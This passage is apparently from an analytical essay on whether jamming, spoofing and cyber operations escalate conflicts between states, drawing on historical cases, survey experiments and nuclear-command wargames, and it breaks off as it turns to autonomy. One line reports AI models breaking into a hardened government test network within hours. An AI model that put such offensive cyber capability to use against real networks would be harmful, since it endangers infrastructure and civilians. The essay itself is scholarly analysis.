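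Almost everything in the IHL columns depends on what a commander should have expected, which is hard to judge when nobody can predict what a machine will do next. A commander should not be able to argue that he expected no harm because he didn't know what the machine would do. If he runs a learning spoofer beside an airport, he can foresee the kind of accident it may cause, even if he can't foresee the signal it will send. Additional Protocol I also prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so real unpredictability counts against him.

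Mistakes are harder to deal with under the Charter. In its 2003 judgment on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered whether mines and other attacks had been aimed specifically at the United States. A government whose cyber agent accidentally entered a foreign hospital's network could cite that judgment to argue that it had not committed an armed attack. The other government would have to decide, possibly within hours, whether to believe that the intrusion was accidental.

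Acts in the cells marked "below force" are not necessarily safe either. Many governments accept a right of self-defence against an imminent armed attack, and a radar screen that suddenly goes blank may look like the start of one. A state could then respond with missiles to an act that was neither force nor an attack, and believe it was acting lawfully.

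## Has electronic warfare made conflicts escalate?

There is no well-known case of a state going to war simply because another state had jammed its radars or radios. But air forces have often jammed just before they attacked, fatal accidents have happened in areas with heavy interference, and governments have sometimes jammed targets they might otherwise have shot at. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

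### Jamming before an attack

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each discovered that dropping strips of metal foil from an aircraft fills radar screens with false echoes. The strips, now called chaff, work best when they are about half as long as the radar's wavelength, which meant about 27 centimetres for Germany's Würzburg radars. Both countries had tested chaff by 1942 but held it back because each expected the other to copy it. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, restricted even research on chaff in case the secret got out.

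Britain ended the restraint by using chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% on earlier raids on the city. German aircraft were dropping chaff over England by that autumn. Records and memoirs survive from both sides, so the evidence is good. By RAND's definition this was arguably an escalation, since both sides thought the first use of chaff crossed a significant line. But Britain would have bombed Hamburg anyway, and both sides had held back for fear of losing an advantage, not of provoking the enemy.

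Israel's attack on Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on 9 June 1982 is the standard example of jamming and deception at the start of an air battle. Israeli drones imitated attacking aircraft, so the Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones. Israel then jammed the radars and destroyed 17 of the 19 missile batteries that day. Syria lost more than 80 aircraft in that week's air battles, and a ceasefire between the two states followed on 11 June. Historians broadly agree on the outcome, but how much the jamming contributed is less certain because most of the detail comes from Israeli and American accounts.

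The evidence is weaker for Israel's strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor on 6 September 2007, after which Syria did not retaliate. Israel confirmed the raid in 2018 but has not explained how its aircraft got past the air defences. *Aviation Week*, citing American officials and engineers, reported in 2007 that the attackers had combined jamming, the bombing of a radar site and an intrusion into the Syrian air-defence network. The report may be right, but it relies on anonymous sources.

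In all three cases a government had already decided to attack, so the jamming didn't cause the escalation. But precedents like the Bekaa Valley help explain why an air force might interpret a blank radar screen as the start of an attack.

### Has interference provoked force?

The closest case to electronic warfare causing escalation is the Gulf of Tonkin incident, although it involved no jamming. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported radar and sonar contacts in bad weather and fired at them for hours. The commander on the scene soon warned that freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway, and on 7 August Congress passed the resolution that he later used to justify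 the wider war.

The evidence for this case is unusually good because Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, went through the intercepted messages. In a study declassified in 2005, he concluded that no attack took place on 4 August 1964. False contacts can therefore lead to real bombing, and someone could create them on purpose with a decoy or a false radar echo. But the first attack had been real, and Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier. A government less ready to act might have waited for daylight before responding.

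Deliberate interference has contributed to a smaller escalation in Korea. South Korean officials counted 1,016 aircraft and 254 ships affected by North Korean jamming over about two weeks in 2012, and Seoul responded by protesting. In June 2024 it went further and suspended a 2018 agreement that limited military activity near the border. By then North Korea had jammed navigation signals and floated hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish into the South. South Korea complained about both, but the balloons got most of the attention, so jamming alone probably would not have led to the suspension.

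### Navigation interference since 2024

The best official figures come from the Baltic. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the governing council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, reproduces data from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden. Interference from Russian territory affected 122,607 flights from January through April 2025, rising from 23,438 in January to 41,282 in April. The affected share of all flights in the region rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, so heavier spring traffic does not fully explain the increase.

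The six governments have a stake in the matter, but their method is sound. Airliners constantly broadcast their position and a measure of its reliability, and ground stations traced the interfering signals to sites that included Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. The International Telecommunication Union also placed the source inside Russia. However, an "affected" flight is one whose navigation data got worse, which does not mean it was in danger. The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) notes that most modern airliners have other ways to determine their position.

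Some of the interference was spoofing. Between November 2024 and February 2025, a transmitter near Rostov gave 293 flights false positions that traced a circle around the city. The effects can last long after an aircraft leaves the area. ICAO gives the example of an Air India flight to Amsterdam that picked up false signals near Smolensk and Rostov before it entered European airspace.

Governments responded with complaints. ICAO's council gave Russia thirty days to report what it had done about the interference, and Russia did not reply. In the autumn of 2025, the agency's assembly condemned Russia. It also condemned North Korea, whose interference ICAO said had also continued despite repeated warnings. Around the same time, interference disturbed the GPS of a Spanish military jet carrying the country's defence minister in the region. Spanish officials treated this as normal for the route.

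The Israeli military acknowledged in April 2024 that it was jamming GPS to protect against attack. Lebanon had already decided to complain to the UN about the effect on its air traffic. An earlier incident suggests how such interference could start a crisis. In September 2023, according to the flight operators' association OPSGROUP, a business jet over Iraq followed false signals and almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance. Iran's air defences had shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people, after mistaking it for a threat.

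### Flight 8243

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The flight encountered both interference and weapons fire, but the evidence for each is separate.

Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* dates the start of "significant GPS interference" to 04:25 UTC. The aircraft then sent no positions for 12 minutes, and probably false ones for a few minutes after that. According to The Times of Central Asia's *"Mayday! Mayday!" Kazakhstan Releases Report on AZAL Plane Crash* (2025), the cockpit recording in Kazakhstan's preliminary report confirms that the crew stopped receiving satellite signals. The allegation of jamming from the ground, however, came from Azerbaijan. The preliminary report advised airlines to assess the risks of flying where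 others have lost GPS, but TASS, the Russian state news agency, noted that the report gave no reason for this advice.

The damage came later, after the captain had given up on landing at Grozny because of the weather and decided to return to Baku, according to a summary by Azerbaijan's transport ministry in JAMnews' *Crashed AZAL plane was fully operational prior to Grozny*. The recorder then picked up two sounds from outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart, and all three hydraulic systems failed within about half a minute. The Astana Times' *Preliminary Report on AZAL Crash Reveals Sonic Boom, Mid-Air Failures* (2025) puts the first sound at 05:13:31, about 48 minutes after the interference began.

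A year after the crash, the investigators reported that warhead fragments had presumably damaged the aircraft, but they could not establish what weapon the fragments came from. They were still analysing data from the two GPS units, according to Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*. However, the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), which Azerbaijan's ministry issued with Russia in April, attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. The technical investigation was still open in May, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026).

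A weapon very probably brought the aircraft down, after GPS interference had begun. The loss of GPS could have kept the crew over Grozny for longer or made the aircraft harder to identify, but the investigators' published findings establish neither. Armed forces also use both interference and missiles against drones, so the two tend to occur in the same places. Russia said that Ukrainian drones were attacking the area at the time.

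The deaths led to a serious quarrel between Azerbaijan and Russia. OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash* describes their relations as deteriorating for most of a year, until President Putin apologised in October 2025. The April 2026 settlement included compensation. Neither state used force against the other, though Azerbaijan, being much weaker, had strong reasons not to.

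### Ships and stray drones

Two oil tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz just after midnight on 17 June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging missiles. Jamming looked like the clear cause. A British maritime monitoring centre had warned of increased interference in the region the day before, and Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that interference was active in the area at the time. It also mentions the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* a month earlier, which people blamed on GPS interference.

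Most of the evidence suggests that an ordinary mistake caused the collision. In Lloyd's List's *Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz*, Richard Smale, a ship-tracking manager and former deck officer, reconstructs how the *Adalynn* turned to port, perhaps unnoticed by the other crew, and the *Front Eagle* then turned to starboard into its path. Ships that close to each other should navigate mainly by radar and eye, which GPS jamming does not affect. Interference had affected the *Front Eagle*'s position broadcasts, but more than 24 hours earlier. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry also blamed a navigational misjudgement, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). Both findings were preliminary, and neither rules out that unreliable instruments had distracted or misled a crew.

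The collision could have escalated the war if either side had mistaken it for an attack. FreightWaves' *‘Dark fleet’ tanker collision sparks fire near Strait of Hormuz* reported that the British centre said the same day it had no evidence of hostile activity. Nobody retaliated. Shipping became more cautious that month. Windward, a company that tracks ships, counted 147 vessels passing through the strait on 9 June and 111 on 15 June, but shipowners were worried about missiles as well as navigation.

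Drones depend on satellite signals more than airliners do, and a drone that strays can carry a warhead into a third country. Baltic News' *International Civil Aviation Organization tells Russia to stop GNSS interference* reports that interference has made drones around the Baltic uncontrollable. In August 2025 a drone crashed and exploded in a field in southern Estonia. Estonia's security service thought the drone was probably Ukrainian and heading for a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming might have thrown it off course. Estonia opened a criminal investigation and did not treat the crash as an attack by Ukraine.

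Poland reacted more strongly a few weeks later, when roughly twenty Russian drones crossed its border. Belarus's chief of the general staff said that jamming by both sides had made drones lose their way. Polish ministers rejected that explanation and called the incursion deliberate, and the number of drones makes an accident hard to believe. Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them, and Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. NATO strengthened its air defences in the east but did not strike Russia. Because jamming is so common in the region, almost any incursion has a possible innocent explanation. This can help a government avoid a fight it doesn't want, but it also lets a state that is testing its neighbour's defences claim that the incursion was an accident.

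### Jamming in place of force

States seem to have jammed, or promised to jam, on at least two occasions when they might have used more force. In September 2018 a Syrian missile fired during an Israeli raid hit a Russian surveillance aircraft by mistake, killing 15 people. Russia blamed Israel but did not threaten to shoot at Israeli aircraft itself. It announced that it would send Syria better air-defence missiles and would jam the navigation, radars and communications of aircraft attacking Syria from over the Mediterranean.

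In July 2019 the American warship *Boxer* brought down an Iranian drone in the Strait of Hormuz. American officials said the ship used jamming, while Iran denied losing a drone. Iran could easily deny the loss because there was no missile launch to explain and no dead pilot, and the denial meant it didn't need to respond. But the ship could have fired at the drone if jamming had failed, so the case is better evidence that jamming was convenient than that it prevented a clash.

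Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, describes a more direct test of how experts see jamming. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a closed workshop as part of a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Participants ranked seven possible responses to a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region, a fast and lethal one by a mass of AI-enabled drones, by how escalatory each response seemed. They usually ranked diplomatic action and electronic warfare as the least escalatory, often together. Missiles and other conventional force came next, alongside cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Participants saw economic sanctions as too slow for an immediate response, and considered a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics by far the most escalatory choice.

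The workshop participants grouped hacking with conventional strikes and jamming with diplomacy, but they were judging their own side's response to an attack already under way, in which jamming would bring down drones over NATO territory. They did not rank jamming across a border in peacetime, and nobody asked how Moscow would see it. Participants also concluded that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, and not on the use of AI in itself. By that standard, jamming seems mild because it usually causes no physical damage, but it would no longer seem mild if it caused an airliner to crash.

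### A release valve or a source of accidents?

Jamming may help prevent escalation because it lets a government act without killing anyone, and its opponent can protest or jam back without losing face. Kunertova cites research by Erik Lin-Greenberg which found that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. Jamming a drone is milder than shooting it down, so it may carry even less risk.

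The other reading is that a state facing little more than a reprimand at ICAO will jam more often, and each additional day of jamming brings another chance of an accident. The Baltic figures fit this reading, as the share of affected flights more than tripled within a year despite the complaints. They don't prove it, because Russia was also facing more Ukrainian drones and might have jammed as much even under harsher diplomatic penalties.

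The danger from the additional exposure depends on the risk per flight. None of the 122,607 affected Baltic flights crashed. As a rough rule, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The upper limit here is therefore one crash in about 41,000 affected flights. At April's level of traffic and interference, a rate that high would mean about one crash a month, so four safe months are weak reassurance by themselves. The real risk is surely much lower, since airliners have backup instruments and years of interference in the region have passed without such a crash. But a small risk matters more when tens of thousands of flights a month are exposed to it.

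An accident would then still have to lead to a conflict, and the record so far suggests that electronic warfare acts more as a release valve. Flight 8243 led to a diplomatic rift, the tankers to an inquiry, and the drones over Poland to consultations. A crisis exercise described by Res Publica, a Lithuanian outlet, also suggests restraint. The organisers told participants that a disruption like one they had already faced had contributed to an airliner disaster, killing civilians from across NATO. Participants still hesitated and debated whether the alliance's commitment to collective defence applied. The exercise is limited evidence, because it concerned hybrid attacks, which include much more than jamming, and its participants did not have to answer to a grieving public.

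On balance, the evidence suggests that governments see jamming as mild and respond mildly to it. It is plausible that unrestrained jamming will eventually cause a serious crisis, but the evidence for this so far consists of near misses and accidents with other likely causes.

The historical record is also a poor sample. Jamming that led to nothing leaves few traces, because armed forces keep it secret and historians have little reason to look for it. A list of famous cases therefore exaggerates how often jamming comes with violence. The record is biased in the other direction too, because a radio signal, unlike a missile, leaves no fragments, so an inquiry into a shooting might miss interference that helped to cause it.

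The Baltic monitoring avoids much of this problem because it also counts uneventful flights. But it covers satellite navigation, while System B, the uncrewed jammer, would jam military radars. There is no comparable public record of that kind of jamming.

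## Do cyber operations make conflicts escalate?

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the American nuclear command system and nearly starts a world war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that the film led President Reagan to order a review of the real system's weaknesses. For decades afterwards, most people who wrote about cyber operations expected them to escalate conflicts easily. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, the political scientist Erica Lonergan calls this the prevailing assumption among practitioners and academics, and says research has only recently begun to change it.

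The assumption that cyber operations escalate conflicts drew on a theory, held by many scholars of international relations, that states go to war partly because they are unsure of each other's intentions and strength. Cyber operations seemed to add to this uncertainty, since the victim may not know who is responsible, what the intruder wants or how far the damage will spread. Attackers also seemed to have an advantage over defenders, which would give states a reason to strike first.

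A conflict can escalate by becoming more intense within computer networks or by spreading from the networks to physical force. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, treat the second as more serious. The evidence for the two kinds of escalation differs a good deal.

### Incidents between rivals and hacking in wartime

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built a data set of publicly known cyber incidents between rival states and recorded how severe each one was and how the target responded. Healey and Jervis report that the three found rivals tended to respond only to the less severe incidents, and usually tried to stop the intrusion rather than escalate. In a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. They again found that states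 showed restraint and that one attack did not usually lead to another.

These data leave out anything governments kept secret. If a state answered a hack with a covert operation that nobody noticed, the data set records no response. Healey and Jervis add that very few officials know both what their country has suffered and what it has done in return.

They also object to looking for escalation in individual attacks and the replies to them, because a government may tolerate several intrusions and then loosen its rules for all future operations. They point instead to the long-term trend. The Pentagon's central cyber force grew from no staff in 1988 to about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018, and operations that had once seemed risky became routine. This is good evidence that conflict has intensified within networks, but it doesn't contradict the finding that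 hacking has rarely led to physical force.

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compiled data on 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 military operations in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016, and tested whether either kind of activity helped to predict the other over the following days. Cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides struggled to respond to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. However, many of the Ukrainian attacks only knocked websites offline for a while, so the study reveals less about what a serious attack on an army's communications would do.

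On the morning Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network. The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that this disrupted Ukrainian communications at the front. It judges that Russian cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and have done negligible damage since, whereas ordinary jamming gave Russian forces a tactical advantage in the battle for Kyiv. The Viasat attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, but NATO did not respond with force.

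Healey and Jervis count themselves among the pessimists, yet in 2020 they accepted that no state had ever answered another state's cyber attack with conventional violence. The nearest exception came in May 2019, when Israel stopped an attempted cyber attack and then bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend. One of the harshest known responses between states came in 2022, when Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after hackers disrupted Albanian government services.

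### How people respond to a hack

Governments might hold back after a cyber attack because past ones have done little harm, or because hacking feels different from bombing. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations using incident data, but in an experiment they can keep the harm constant and change only the means of attack.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published survey research on cyber attacks and escalation in 2019. In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site, they describe a survey of almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Each person read about a cyber attack, a conventional air attack or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with consequences that ranged from mild to severe. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes after a cyber attack, 55% after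 a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

The number of deaths was the same in all three cases, so people were responding to the means as well as the harm. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the cleared strips that stop a forest fire from spreading. It implies that if System A, the loitering munition, bombed an air-defence centre and System D, the cyber agent, caused the same number of deaths there with code, the public would demand less revenge for the cyber attack. Still, 42% is a large minority. Kreps and Schneider also suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands, in which case the gap might disappear after a real one.

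Later surveys found that whether an attack kills people matters a great deal to the public, though deaths may not be a sharp threshold for retaliation. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) showed television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorism to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyber terrorism produced strong support for retaliation only when it killed people, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour retaliation in kind. Support for harsher responses rose with the harm, but respondents thought billions of dollars of economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022).

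Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans and found less support for retaliation when it was less certain who was responsible for an attack.

In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no known sponsor. Each cadet chose one response. Cadets were more likely to escalate when the attack was more deniable, but they preferred milder retaliation.

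Part of this result follows from how Sukin and Hedgecock define escalation, as a move from covert to overt means or from a proxy to its sponsor. A cadet can escalate in either way after a cyber attack by insurgents, but an armed attack by the Iranian army is already overt and already comes from the sponsor, so neither move is possible. The finding about milder retaliation does not depend on this definition. It suggests that a hack may provoke a response that counts as escalation but is still less violent than the usual response to a bombing.

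Experts disagree about where cyber operations and electronic warfare belong on the escalation ladder. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2020) puts cyber operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom, beside diplomacy and sanctions, and electronic warfare higher, with drone strikes and shows of force. Participants in the NATO workshop that Kunertova describes roughly reversed that order, perhaps partly because they were thinking of jamming drones that were already attacking. A jammer and a cyber agent that blind the same radar could therefore provoke different reactions, and it isn't clear which reaction would be stronger.

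### Why hacking is a poor tool for escalation

Lonergan, who then published as Erica Borghard, offered an explanation for the restraint with Shawn Lonergan in a 2019 article, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. A government that wants to escalate needs a weapon that is ready, has a predictable effect and does enough damage to matter. By their account, which Healey and Jervis summarise, cyber weapons often fail on all of these points:

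- An operation may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, because the attacker must first find a way into the particular network and then keep that access.
- Its effects are uncertain and often limited.
- Using it has a cost, because the victim can find the flaw that the attacker exploited and close it.
- The victim has few suitable ways to respond with physical force, so even a government that wants to retaliate may not find a proportionate target.

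The first and third points stem largely from the need for human labour and skill. Access is slow to build because trained people have to explore each network and write tools for it, and experts need a long time to find a replacement for a lost flaw. Effects are uncertain partly because operators have limited time to learn about a foreign system. GPT-6 models broke into AISI's hardened test network within hours or days, which suggests that at least the amount of human labour required is falling.

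The other points depend less on labour. If an air-defence network's owners can rebuild it in two days, they can do so however little labour an agent needed to break into it. The shortage of suitable physical responses comes from politics and the kind of damage hacking causes, so it would remain even if hacking took no labour.

### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had already blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers that month. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then cancelled them at the last minute, saying they might have killed about 150 people. He let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead. American officials later told reporters it had damaged a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on tankers. Iran's communications minister said American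 cyber attacks had not succeeded.

Healey and Jervis use this as their main example of a "pressure release". Trump could respond without killing anyone, and he correctly expected that Iran would not retaliate violently. Iran had the same option. American and allied officials told the *New York Times* that Iran's supreme leader was blocking any large direct retaliation while allowing cyber activity to continue.

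The case is good evidence that a cyber operation can take place in a tense crisis without making it worse, but weaker evidence that the operation prevented the air strikes. Press reports said that Cyber Command had prepared it for weeks, which also fits Borghard and Lonergan's point about slow access. Trump said he cancelled the strikes because of the likely death toll, so he might have done so without a cyber option. The release of tension was also brief. In September, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in an attack that Washington attributed to Iran, and the following January an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

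### Intrusions that look like preparations

Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) explains how two states that only want to protect themselves could still frighten each other. To learn what a rival's hackers are planning, a state breaks into the rival's networks. The rival discovers the intruder but can't tell whether it means to spy or to sabotage, because both begin with hidden access. The rival assumes the worst and breaks into more networks itself, which the first state then discovers.

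In a crisis, the defender also has less time to investigate. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) considered how cyber operations might cause escalation between the United States and China. They chose these two countries because any effect of hacking on the decision to use force should be easiest to see there. But the two had not had a military crisis since both built up their cyber forces, so the paper relies on doctrine and known operations rather than an actual case.

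Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) applies the argument to nuclear forces. A state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under attack because it mistakes espionage for an attack, because malware spreads by accident from conventional systems to nuclear ones, or because it blames its opponent for what a third country did. Malware can spread this way when conventional and nuclear forces share networks, which is called entanglement. Acton adds that fear of losing control over nuclear weapons could create pressure to use them early, whether or not hackers could disable them.

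In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict, partly because many of the networks held little worth spying on. China denied involvement. The United States published warnings and, with a court's permission, removed the hackers' malware from routers they had used. It did not use force, which supports sceptics such as Beckerman (2022), who criticises "catastrophism" about the dilemma. But no war was in prospect at the time, and the United States might have reacted quite differently if it had found the same intrusions while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan.

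### Calm in peacetime, dangerous in a crisis

Healey and Jervis think that both camps are right, but about different circumstances. In relative peace, cyber operations tend to calm disputes because they are covert and temporary and rarely kill anyone. Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could change. First, a cyber conflict over increasingly vital systems could itself cause a crisis. Second, a crisis with other causes could make governments willing to order riskier cyber operations. Third, the same properties that made cyber operations calming could make them dangerous, which they call the escalation inversion.

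The inversion depends on timing. Secret access to an enemy network is most useful before the enemy finds it, and the enemy will search harder and disconnect more systems as war approaches. So a commander who expects war anyway has a reason to use the access now. Since the operation kills nobody and its effects are reversible, it may also seem low-risk. The other side can reason the same way and may want to act first. Healey and Jervis compare this to 1914, when mobilisation timetables pressed governments to move before their rivals did.

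They also read the survey by Kreps and Schneider less hopefully than its authors do. If Americans would react mildly even to a cyber attack that kills people, an adversary has more reason to try one. An adversary who relied on the 42% figure and misjudged how the American president would respond could start a war by mistake.

The evidence for the peacetime half of this theory is much better than for the crisis half. Healey and Jervis support the crisis half with logic, historical analogy and the judgment of people such as Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official who called the incentives to begin a war with a large cyber and space attack "enormous". In a March 2025 article for the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Healey and a co-author still accepted that the doubters accurately explain why cyber conflict had not yet led to conventional war.

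Armed conflicts in 2025 and 2026 provide some new evidence. In June 2025, Israel had been bombing Iran for several days when a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at the Iranian bank Sepah. The group also took about $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and made the money unrecoverable. American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later listed Cyber Command among the forces that had supported the strikes. Iran answered the strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar.

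On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Caine said that Cyber Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft, and Trump attributed the darkness in the city to "a certain expertise that we have". Neither explained how much of the blackout hacking had caused.

These cases fit one part of the inversion, because armed forces used cyber operations at or near the start of the violence, when surprise was most valuable. The governments had already decided to use force, as Israel had before it jammed Syrian radars in 1982, so the cases do not show that hacking caused the violence. But each such raid gives other states more reason to treat a sudden failure of their networks as a warning of air strikes.

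India and Pakistan came closer to the case that worries theorists most. The two nuclear powers exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days in May 2025. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra later counted about 1.5 million attempted cyber attacks, of which about 150 succeeded. A claim also spread that Pakistani hackers had disabled 70% of India's power grid, but the Indian government denied it. False claims like this can add to the confusion in a crisis even when no attack has happened. There is no public sign that hacking prolonged or shortened the fighting, which ended in a ceasefire.

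In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, published by the Atlantic Council in 2022, Michael Fischerkeller warned against expecting cyber operations to calm a military crisis. He wrote that no two nuclear-armed peers had yet used them against each other in such a crisis. In the version published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, he calls the claims that cyber operations help to defuse crises "extrapolations rather than direct findings". The fighting of May 2025 somewhat weakens his point about nuclear-armed peers, but the known hacking was mostly minor, and nobody has reported an attack on either side's nuclear command.

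### Wargames on nuclear command

Since no such attack is on record, Schneider and colleagues used a wargame to study how people might decide. The 580 players formed 115 teams and played in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and most had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

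The teams differed in only two respects, which the organisers assigned at random. Some had an "exploit", a secret way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning they learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own system. Other teams had both or neither. The exploit and the vulnerability were described in nearly identical words, each with a high probability of success and an uncertain duration.

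No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only the exploit used them, compared with 11% of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability, and none of the others. If fear of losing one's weapons leads to early use, the vulnerable teams should have used them most often. Many vulnerable players instead said that doubts about their own system had made them more cautious.

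These percentages represent few teams: if the groups were equal in size, 21% would be about six teams and 11% about three. Still, if the exploit had made no difference, there would be only about a one in 700 chance that all nine teams were among those that had it.

The exploit was also popular. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Players often described it as a less escalatory option, although it was an attack on another country's nuclear command during an invasion. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the exploit with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces. Only four planned such attacks without it. Having the exploit, which players chose because it seemed mild, thus helped convince them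 that they could safely carry out much more violent attacks.

Vulnerability also created a slower danger, because some teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the command network. Such measures deter an attacker but make an accidental launch more likely.

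The wargames are limited evidence because the players were not heads of government, knew that nobody would die, and faced no live opponent who could respond to their moves. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit stronger than a well-designed command system would probably allow, so the results show how people behave when they believe such an exploit works. That belief may matter more than the exploit's actual strength, since leaders can be overconfident about real exploits too.

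In an interview with the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider said uncertainty about hacking had slowed players down in her other games as well. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that a network's layout helps determine which kind of escalation is likely. If a few large hubs carry most of the traffic and serve only nuclear forces, an attacker can be fairly sure of the effect, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an attack on them in a conventional war may look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent, and the main risk is inadvertent escalation. A dense network with many routes is harder to disable, but if nuclear and conventional forces share it, its complexity makes accidents more likely. These are hypotheses drawn from network theory and existing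 research, and no one has yet tested them on a real nuclear network.

### Who ran the operations in the record

The evidence of restraint comes mostly from periods without a major crisis, and that restraint has not been tested in a full-scale war between nuclear powers. The incident data and the Ukrainian data both end in 2016. The evidence also comes from operations that people ran. Stuxnet and NotPetya acted without supervision once released, but people had chosen the target or the timing and set the code's rules in advance. Even in the AI-assisted espionage campaign of 2025, human operators approved each major step.

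Human control may have contributed to the restraint. Players in Schneider's games hesitated when they were uncertain, and Trump had time to reconsider an air strike while a cyber operation that had taken weeks to prepare went ahead. People in government also made the decisions not to respond that Valeriano, Jensen and Maness recorded. None of the studies compares an operation run by people with one in which software chose the targets, so they don't show whether autonomy would change the result.

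## What does autonomy add to the risk of escalation?

There is no public record of a crisis in which software chose the targets for jamming or hacking, so the argument that autonomy adds danger rests on causal mechanisms and on evidence from neighbouring fields. Five mechanisms come up most often: speed, scope, signals, entanglement and use. Jammers and cyber agents probably add more risk by disrupting the wrong thing, above all something connected with nuclear forces, than by acting quickly, although speed gets most of the attention.

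### Speed

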